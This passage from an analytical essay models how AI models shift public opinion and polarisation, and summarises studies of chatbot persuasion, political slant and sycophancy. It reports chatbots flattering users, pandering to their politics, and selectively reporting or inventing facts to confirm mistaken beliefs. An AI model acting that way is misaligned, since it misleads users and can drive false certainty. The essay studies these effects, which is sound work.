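These values were measured immediately after a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade. For ordinary use, β is probably much lower. Eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, and informative answers had no detectable effect. The value of β also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Using a single constant β for all assistants, questions and users is therefore a considerable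 simplification.

An ε of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to reconcile with the finding that opponents move further than everyone else. Once a conversation has begun, most people's confidence range for a chatbot that gives reasons seems to cover at least half the scale, and for many it may have no limit. The evidence is weakest for people at the very end of the scale, because the experiments group them with milder opponents. A more direct test would report the movement at each starting point from 0 to 100 and check whether it shrinks at the far end.

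These values make one way of polarising opinion less likely. In the three-person example, the source split the group only when its weight was above 0.5 and the confidence range was 0.25. The experiments suggest a lower weight and a wider range, so an assistant that everyone uses should shift the opinions of the whole group.

A model could represent the choice to consult an assistant separately, as a rate of contact that depends on distance. Suppose one camp stands at 0.3, another at 0.7 and the assistant at 0.9, and both camps react to it with β = 0.2 and the rate of fading used above. If both consult it every four weeks, they reach about 0.48 and 0.76 immediately after each conversation, and the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.28. If the nearer camp consults it every week and the other never does, the nearer camp reaches 0.81 while the other stays at 0.3, and the gap widens to 0.51.

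If the distant camp consults the assistant only once every four weeks while the nearer camp still consults it weekly, the gap after a week in which both use it is about 0.33, narrower than at the start. Whether the assistant divides the two camps therefore depends mainly on whether the distant camp uses it at all, which a persuasion experiment cannot measure if it assigns everyone a chatbot.

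## Several assistants that give different answers

People who dislike one assistant's answers can switch to another. If half of a population follows an assistant with one fixed opinion and half follows an assistant with a different one, the two halves never agree, even if nobody ignores anyone else's opinion.

### Two fixed sources

Suppose half of the users consult an assistant at a and the other half consult one at b, where b is the higher opinion. In every round, each person gives a weight of β to their own assistant and the remaining 1 − β to the average opinion of the whole population, M:

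new opinion of the first assistant's users = βa + (1 − β)M

new opinion of the second assistant's users = βb + (1 − β)M

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the shared term and leaves a gap of β(b − a). With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the gap is 0.16. The formula has no confidence range because everyone in this model listens to everyone else.

The table follows a population in which everyone starts at 0.3.

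| Round | Users of the assistant at 0.1 | Users of the assistant at 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.420 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.452 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.514 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| Eventually | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.160 |

The gap reaches its full size in one round, while the average takes much longer to rise to 0.5, midway between the assistants. Users of the lower assistant first drop to 0.26 and then rise to 0.42, well above where they started. Their assistant stays at 0.1 throughout, but the other half of the population pulls them up.

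Starting opinions affect neither the final gap nor the final average. Two camps that began at 0.3 and 0.7 would also end up 0.16 apart, so a before-and-after study would find that the gap had narrowed from 0.40. Without assistants, though, averaging would have closed the gap completely. Whether the assistants seem to divide people or bring them together therefore depends on whether the final gap is compared with the starting gap or with the outcome without assistants.

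The assistants' market shares affect the average but not the gap between the two groups. If 90 per cent of people used the assistant at 0.1, the average would settle at 0.18, and the two groups at about 0.16 and 0.32.

### Users who consult both

If everyone divides the weight β equally between the two assistants, everyone makes the same update, so the population agrees after one round and moves towards 0.5. If people instead give three quarters of that weight to a favourite and a quarter to the other, the gap between the two groups is 0.08, half what it is when each person uses only one assistant. If some people use one assistant, some use the other and some use both equally, three groups remain, at 0.42, 0.5 and 0.58.

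People might also consult one assistant at a time, picking at random in each round. As in the earlier example of two sources heard in random order, each person's opinion then ends up switching between 0.42 and 0.58. A single survey would find two groups 0.16 apart, just as if users had sorted themselves, but a second survey would find different people in each group. Researchers could distinguish the two situations only by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

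### Opinion leaders and random networks

Research on opinion leaders has already covered two rival sources. In *Shifting Opinions in a Social Network Through Leader Selection*, Yi, Castiglia and Patterson (2019) studied a directed network with two parties. One party's leaders hold a fixed opinion of 0 and the other's a fixed opinion of 1, while everyone else averages the opinions of the people they follow. Each follower's opinion settles at a value that doesn't depend on the followers' starting opinions. In a second version, the leaders are ordinary members of the network who listen to both their neighbours and an outside source with a fixed opinion, much like the users of an assistant.

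Yi and colleagues relate the balance between the parties to random walks, which can be used to calculate anyone's final opinion. A walk starts at one person and repeatedly moves to somebody the current person listens to, chosen in proportion to the weights, until it reaches a fixed source. The starting person's final opinion is the average of the sources' opinions, weighted by the chance of reaching each one. In the worked example, a walk from a user of the assistant at 0.9 goes straight to that assistant with probability 0.2. Otherwise it moves to a random member of the population, from whom it is equally likely to end at either assistant. The total chance of reaching the assistant at 0.9 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the user's final opinion is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, as in the table.

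How people combine what they hear matters as much as the sources' positions. Boccara (2007), in *Models of Opinion Formation*, simulated 20 populations of 1,000 people. In each population, the 10% of people with the most listeners held a fixed opinion of either 0.4 or 0.6. Everyone else started with an opinion between 0 and 1 and listened to one to seven people.

In one version, people who changed their minds copied the best-informed person they listened to. After 500 rounds, 43 per cent of the population stood at 0.4 and 40 per cent at 0.6. In another version, they adopted a weighted average of everyone they listened to. Then 74 per cent ended up between the two groups of leaders, with a peak at 0.5, and fewer than 6 per cent moved to one of the leaders' positions. Copying is like setting β to 1, which makes the gap as wide as the distance between the sources. People who treat an assistant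 as the final authority on a question would therefore end up much further from a rival's users than people who treat it as one source among several.

The formula for the gap makes the unrealistic assumption that everyone hears the average opinion of the whole population. Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, prove that it also holds, on average, in very large random networks where each person listens to only a few others. In each round of their model, people give weight c to the people they listen to, weight d to an outside signal such as the news, and any remaining weight to their own current opinion. The weight d corresponds to β. As long as d is above zero, the distribution of opinions quickly settles into a stable pattern that doesn't depend on anyone's starting opinion, though individuals' opinions may keep changing.

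Their results also show when the pattern looks like consensus and when it looks like polarisation. If c + d = 1 and everyone has someone to listen to, then

average opinion of one type of person = d × that type's average signal + c × the whole population's average signal

For two types, the difference between these averages is d times the difference between their signals, which is β(b − a) again. Opinions come close to consensus if d is small or everyone receives nearly the same signal, and they polarise if d is not small and different types receive clearly different signals.

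In one simulation, 1,000 people each listened to about 30 others, and the signals favoured whichever side a person already leaned towards. On a scale of 0 to 1, the signals averaged 0.11 for one side and 0.89 for the other. The two sides' opinions settled around 0.32 and 0.68, with a typical spread of only 0.05 within each, so they hardly overlapped. The gap of 0.37 implies a d of about 0.47. In another simulation the signals were more extreme, always 0 or 1, but each person received both kinds at random, d was close to zero, and opinions gathered near the middle.

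These theorems assume that people's choice of whom to listen to has nothing to do with their politics. Fraiman and colleagues expect more polarisation if people mostly listen to others on their own side. The two-assistant example can be extended to give an idea of the size of this effect. If people give a share s of their conversational weight to users of their own assistant and the rest to users of the other, the gap becomes

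β(b − a) / (1 − (1 − β)(2s − 1))

The gap between the two groups is 0.16 when s = 0.5, as in the original case, and 0.31 when s = 0.8. If the groups never talk to each other, the gap is 0.8, the full distance between the assistants.

### Whether assistants differ

Two assistants can keep people apart only if b − a is reasonably large, but most models seem to lean in similar directions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, compared nine models from five families, including GPT, Llama and Qwen. They asked the models to state opinions on contested topics, and to improve people's posts without changing their meaning. Models from different families gave largely similar opinions and shifted the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers suggest that this is because the models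 were trained on much the same internet data. But eight of the nine models have openly available weights, and several are small, so they may not be typical of the assistants most people use.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) also finds a common lean, with models from several families more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning users in political arguments. Further training on different political material could change this pattern substantially, so it is not inevitable.

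*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a political test, and another in which models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Its article *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that only xAI's Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics, although some overtly conservative chatbots had appeared on right-wing social media.

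The developers' own tests can show whether a model treats both political sides alike, but they don't place it on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts and scores its own and its competitors' models for even-handedness. Two models could earn the same score for even-handedness and still give different answers to a user who insisted on knowing their view.

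Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which a simulated user asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. When the user had revealed nothing about their own politics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always took a position on abortion, and its answers averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 1 (legal in all cases). Grok 4.3 declined 98 per cent of the time, and the assistants from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek declined every time. Setting out both sides without endorsing either counted as declining. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers to every user.

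On contested questions, then, the assistants differed most in whether they answered at all. When they did answer, the differences could be large. Strongly liberal users received an average answer of 0.84 on abortion from GPT-5.5 and about 0.41 from Grok, though Grok seldom gave them one. (Most of the assistants also adjusted their answers to the user's politics.)

In the model, an assistant that always declines to answer has a different effect from one with a moderate opinion. Suppose half of the population uses an assistant at 0.9 and the other half uses one that always declines. The second half then hears only other people, so the assistant at 0.9 is the only fixed source and everyone ends up at 0.9. If the second assistant took a firm position at 0.5 instead, the average would settle at 0.7 and a gap of 0.08 would remain. Declining therefore avoids a lasting division but lets the other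 assistant determine everyone's final opinion. In practice, an assistant that sets out both sides may still have some influence, so its effect would fall between these two cases.

Assistants also disagree about facts. *@Grok Is This True?* examines 1.67 million requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to fact-check posts. The two assistants agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 per cent. Political slant may not explain much of this disagreement, since human fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 64 per cent of a sample of posts.

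### How one guideline changed Grok's slant

A company can deliberately set the position its assistant takes. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also model how an AI's slant spreads between people, audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok adds background to a user's post. X publishes Grok's instructions for this feature, so the researchers could recreate it and change the instructions one at a time.

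The study used 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for 1,170 claims in total. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post's view and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's view and only 4 per cent opposed it. In the study's statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

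The published instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers removed each in turn and had Grok explain the posts again. Only the third guideline significantly increased the slant. It calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" and doesn't mention abortion or politics. This guideline accounted for 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

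The audit covers one topic and a small number of posts, and the researchers ran the feature through xAI's developer interface rather than on X. It is still good evidence that a single sentence can change a source's position. It also shows that Grok is not quite a fixed source in this feature, since on both sides of the debate its claims supported the post more often than they opposed it.

A new release can have a similar effect. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. The formula's a and b are therefore constant only until a developer changes them, and users cannot easily notice when that happens.

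### Whether users sort themselves by politics

There is little evidence on which assistants people of different politics use. The best recent survey, by the Pew Research Center, questioned 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats use chatbots, counting people who lean towards each party. These figures do not show whether the two groups use the same chatbots.

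The figures for individual brands leave limited room for sorting, because about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44 per cent of adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot, 14 per cent Meta AI, 8 per cent Grok, 6 per cent Claude and 3 per cent Character.ai. These figures total 116 per cent, but only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has tried more than two. Only about 5 per cent of adults use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so at least three eighths of Grok's users must also use ChatGPT. However, the survey counts anyone who ever uses a brand, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and asks Grok about politics every day counts as a user of both.

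In *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats had used ChatGPT recently, which suggests little sorting by party, at least for the largest brand. Differences in how much people use AI may also have little to do with politics. *The Politics of AI* finds that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans frequently used AI at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for education.

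Some narrower groups show clearer signs of sorting. *@Grok Is This True?* found that people who asked Grok to check a post on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, a survey of 68 campaign professionals by anchorchange, found that Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. These groups are small or unusual, and the survey's ChatGPT result doesn't hold among ordinary voters, where Democrats and Republicans use it about equally.

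The parties' attitudes towards assistants may be dividing faster than their use of them. Axios (2026) reports a poll in which the difference between the parties' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point to 12 in two years. People who hear the same assistants can also divide over which ones they trust. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, also in *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks if they knew that Grok had written them, but there was no such difference for Perplexity. If each camp gives most weight to a different assistant, a gap between their opinions remains even though everyone hears both.

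People do sort themselves by politics when the chatbots' leanings are obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Of the liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2 per cent of the conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In a companion experiment, 412 people had to use both, and each chatbot changed their trust in headlines even when its politics differed from theirs. The persuasion experiments also found that people were influenced by a chatbot from the other side, but many would not have chosen to use one.

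Imperfect sorting narrows the gap between the parties. If each person uses one of two assistants, the gap is β(b − a) times the difference between the parties in the share of people who use the assistant at b. In the choices that He and colleagues observed, this difference is 64.2 − 11.2 = 53 percentage points, which would shrink the gap of 0.16 in the worked example to about 0.085. If the difference were only 5 points, as in the market research figures for ChatGPT, the gap would be 0.008, less than one point on a 100-point scale. These gaps all assume assistants at 0.1 and 0.9 and a source weight of 0.2, which is probably much too high for ordinary use.

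## Assistants that agree with each user

A single assistant can give different users different answers, each close to the user's own view. In *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, language models posed as users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The chatbots accommodated users with extreme views the most.

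This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy, and it extends beyond politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. A fully sycophantic assistant has no position of its own, so the results for fixed sources don't apply to it directly.

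### Whether the influence is still one-way

Within a conversation, a sycophantic assistant influences its user, and the user influences its answers. The user's influence ends with the conversation, apart from any later training on user ratings, so the next user meets the same model. A network diagram could represent this by giving each user a private copy of the assistant, linked in both directions with that user and with nobody else. Across the population, influence therefore still runs only one way, from the assistant to its users.

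If the assistant simply repeats the user's opinion, x, the update becomes

new opinion = βx + (1 − β) × average of the people they hear

When an assistant agrees with each user, the source weight β becomes extra weight on the user's own opinion. The assistant therefore slows changes in users' opinions but doesn't draw them toward any particular view.

Most assistants probably fall between an echo and a fixed source. Suppose a share c of the answer reflects the user's view and the rest reflects a fixed view, a. The effective source weight is then β(1 − c), so partial sycophancy slows a population that always heeds the assistant, but the population still ends up at a. With β = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the effective weight is 0.1 and the population takes roughly twice as many rounds to get there.

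### Two camps and an agreeable assistant

An assistant might also go further than the user, for example by supplying new arguments for what the user already believes. Suppose it returns each user's view pushed a distance δ further from the middle of the scale, 0.5. Suppose also that there are two equal camps, one on each side of the middle and both at a distance m from it.

If people also hear the whole population, the average they hear is 0.5, which is a distance of zero from the middle. After one round,

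new m = β(m + δ)

The camps stop moving when the new m equals the old one, which happens at m = βδ/(1 − β). With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, m is 0.025, so the camps settle at 0.475 and 0.525 wherever they started. The gap of 0.05 is less than a third of the gap that two fixed assistants at 0.1 and 0.9 produced with the same source weight.

If people hear only their own camp, nothing pulls them back, and

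new m = β(m + δ) + (1 − β)m = m + βδ

Each camp now drifts outwards by 0.02 every round. Camps that start at 0.4 and 0.6 reach 0.1 and 0.9 after 15 rounds. By then the assistant's answers have reached the ends of the scale and can go no further, so the camps approach them more and more slowly.

Most people are in neither situation. If they give a share s of their conversational weight to their own camp and the rest to the other, the camps settle at

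m = βδ / (2(1 − β)(1 − s))

| Share of conversation within own camp | Final distance from the middle | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
| 80% | 0.063 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

Doubling δ doubles the final gap, and so does halving people's contact with the other camp. The same assistant can therefore be almost harmless in a mixed population and very divisive in a segregated one.

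If everyone hears the whole population, a pure echo (δ = 0) delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. Without an assistant, camps at 0.4 and 0.6 would agree in one round. With an echo and β = 0.2, they are still 0.04 apart after one round and 0.008 apart after two. At β = 0.9, the gap takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size. Camps that never hear each other stay where they are.

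δ could be negative, because an assistant may praise a user's view and still mention facts that draw the user towards the middle.

### How far a chatbot gives way

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both sides of a conversation. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement that opposed their view and could search the web. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. In one of these two groups, the chatbot also received personal details, including the participant's age, occupation and written argument on the topic.

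Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. To get the chatbot's final position, the researchers gave it the finished conversation and prompted it for a rating. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, counting moves in either direction.

| Group | Change in people | Change in chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
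| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot did not change their opinions measurably more than people who read a statement. The standard chatbot's position changed considerably, and the average gap between it and its user fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 89 of the 166 conversations across both chatbot groups, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. The chatbot usually moved towards neutrality without changing sides.

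If most of its movement was towards the user, the standard chatbot covered about a third of the initial gap (a c of about 0.34). The personalised one covered about 0.42. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies the shifts, but the difference between the two chatbots is only about 1.7 standard errors, based on the published averages, so it could be chance. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They found that personal information increases emotional agreement, while its effect on a model's independence of judgement depends on the model's role in the conversation.

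Appeals to emotion were among the users' most effective tactics, and about 40 per cent of them preceded a change in the chatbot's stance. Participants also underestimated how far the chatbot had moved towards their views. A user may therefore take the final answer as independent support for a view they already held.

The small change in people's opinions seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which opponents moved by 15 or more points out of 100. The difference may be partly because the comparison group here also read an opposing argument. The chatbot also weakened its own case as it gave way. The study was small, with about 83 people in each group, so it could have missed an effect of several points. (The paper reports a total of 259 people after exclusions, but its groups add up to 249.)

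### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Sycophancy can make people certain even when they reason correctly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model users who revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule and assume that an assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world. The assistant instead produces examples that would be typical if the hypothesis the user has just stated were true.

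Suppose 100 people each give hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 and its rival, B, 0.4. A certain kind of example turns up 60 per cent of the time if A is true and 40 per cent if B is true. Each person states one hypothesis, choosing A with a probability of 0.6. On average, 52 people then see an example that favours A, and their belief in A rises to 0.69. The other 48 see one that favours B, and their belief in A falls to 0.50, so the average across all 100 is still 0.60.

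Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally. The population's average probability for each hypothesis stays the same however long the conversations last, but individuals grow increasingly certain of one hypothesis or the other. In the example, about 60 people eventually become sure of A and about 40 sure of B, so people who began in complete agreement end up at opposite ends of the scale. This happens whichever hypothesis is true.

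Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, let some real evidence through. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations, of which one support project has documented almost 300. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The user states one of two opposing views, choosing each with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
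2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's statement, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates by Bayes's rule.

Each claim multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, so a user who starts at 50 per cent confidence passes 99 per cent after hearing 12 more claims for one side than for the other.

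The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), hardly any simulated users became 99 per cent sure of the false view. With an always sycophantic chatbot (π = 1), half did, and the rest moved towards the true view. Even π = 0.1 produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for real models. Although the chatbot in this model has no aim of its own, small early differences in what users say are enough to separate people who started with identical beliefs.

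Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps only partly, because it can still choose which true facts to report. In 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6²), at least one of the two facts favours the false view, so the chatbot can support a mistaken user without saying anything untrue.

Warning users also helps only partly. Users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and who estimate π during the conversation, are much less likely to become sure of the false view. They remain at some risk when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but above that range they can detect the sycophancy. For these informed users, a chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that invents facts, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

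### When users also hear other people

Users in both models talk only to the assistant, so they are comparable to the isolated camps in the two-camp model. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds neighbours. A sycophantic AI reinforces a false belief in each person, while conformity keeps each person's opinion close to their neighbours' opinions. A simulated network of 1,000 people keeps the false belief because the AI reinforces it in everyone's neighbours too. Conversation helps in the two-camp model because the camps err in opposite directions and their errors cancel.

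The network escapes the false belief if a few well-connected people, the "teachers" of the title, move steadily towards the truth and ignore their neighbours. Ghosh and colleagues also compare strategies with the same budget, meaning the teachers' share of network connections multiplied by the speed at which they learn. If the teachers start deep enough in the false belief, a few highly connected teachers who learn quickly free the network sooner than many who learn slowly. Ghosh and colleagues assume the teachers' steady progress, so their model doesn't explain how the teachers come to resist the AI.

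In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Language models played both the humans and the assistant. Over seven rounds, each simulated person exchanged ratings and short explanations with others and, in most versions, with an assistant told to agree, disagree or stay neutral. Some groups had four very similar people, and others had seven people of varying similarity.

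The researchers compared the final average rating with that of discussions without an assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about the user shifted the average by 0.069 points on a five-point scale. A disagreeing assistant shifted it by 0.123, or by 0.211 if it had the user's profile. Agreeing assistants had less effect than disagreeing ones, perhaps because people who already hold an extreme view cannot move much further.

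In groups of similar people, the neutral assistant's effect rose to 0.123. Grisold and Schneider suggest that the assistant interrupts how members of such groups reinforce each other's views. This fits the two-camp model, in which an assistant has the most effect on people who hear only their own side.

The simulation can't show whether agreeable assistants polarise people, because equal shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The simulated people are also language models, which may agree too readily with what they read. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on real people.

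### Political attitudes become slightly more extreme

The most direct evidence on political opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o (described in detail in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to challenge them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

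*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. If people on both sides of an issue moved 2.68 points towards their own extreme on a 100-point scale, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points.

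The second experiment extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots offered facts, the validating one left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one. When they offered none, there was no difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A positive δ therefore seems to come from one-sided information, and an assistant could be much less validating without being any less polarising.

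Agreement may also have a different effect if it seems to come from an opponent. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a Democratic or Republican identity and had it agree or disagree with the participant. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing as a member of the participant's own party or agreeing as a member of the other. An ordinary assistant has no declared party, so it is unclear which of these cases it resembles.

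### Thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment on a much wider range of questions, in which an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of thirty tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and judging a policy that raised both incomes and prices. After saying which way they leaned, they either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. Some chatbots had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

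The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. Both groups moved towards each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only borderline significant increase was in a task about the price of two bags of coffee.

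The more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning in 77 per cent of its arguments, changed the gap by only −0.033 standard deviations. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but the other effects of the conversation offset it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The ordinary chatbot most likely narrowed the gap by giving people new information. People who lean one way have probably already thought of the reasons for their view, so the opposing arguments are more likely to be new to them. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. If people had been reacting against the flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, since the gap didn't narrow more on tasks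 that people spent longer on.

A straight line through the two chatbots' results puts δ at zero when about 80 per cent of the arguments favour the user, and above zero when the share is higher. Two points are a weak basis for this estimate, and the threshold surely varies with the question. But current assistants seem to be below that threshold for decisions like these. The researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, with no clear trend over time.

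### Why the results differ

In both experiments, an ordinary chatbot did not push people apart, but a more sycophantic one left them further apart than the ordinary one did. The experiments differ on whether a deliberately sycophantic chatbot polarises people overall, perhaps because they used different topics. Most people have already heard the arguments about gun control, so an opposing argument from a chatbot tells them little, whereas few have thought about how to divide a budget between two goods in a laboratory task.

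A rule-guessing experiment by Batista and Griffiths gives a less favourable picture of ordinary chatbots. They told 557 people that 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed the rule, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them further examples.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
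| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions affected people in much the same way as one told to confirm their guesses. A person who guessed "numbers that increase by two" would typically see more such numbers, and had no other evidence. In the decision tasks, the chatbot also raised opposing arguments, and participants could check its advice against a full description of the problem.

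The studies also differ in what they compare. The rule-guessing experiment compared kinds of chatbot feedback, and nobody guessed without a chatbot, so it shows that agreeable examples are worse than random ones but not that people would do better alone. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict, but they too compared it with another AI, one that was less sycophantic.

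Some of the disagreement disappears once confidence is distinguished from opinion. In the decision experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their choices, but it also made those choices more similar. A chatbot can therefore increase confidence, as Batista and Griffiths found, without increasing polarisation.

The findings on what users want also seem to conflict. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred validating chatbots and considered them unbiased. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But Rathje and colleagues compared validation with open disagreement, whereas the other study compared strong sycophancy with the ordinary amount. Users may like an assistant that mostly agrees with them but lose interest if it always does.

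Length of exposure is the hardest difference to assess. The chatbot in the decision experiment sent four or five messages per conversation. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, five supportive claims would raise a user's confidence from 50 per cent to at most 88 per cent, short of the 99 per cent that counts as a delusional spiral. Short experiments therefore can't rule out the spirals that the model predicts over 100 rounds. In the decision experiment, people who used AI at least weekly were drawn together more than others, which is mildly reassuring, but they may also differ from other people in other ways.

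The longest study of sycophancy concerns relationships rather than politics. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. If people who find human company more effortful also give less weight to other people's opinions, β rises. In the two-camp model with δ = 0.1, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples each camp's final distance from the middle, from 0.025 to 0.1, even though the assistant is no more sycophantic.

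## How conversation between people spreads an assistant's influence

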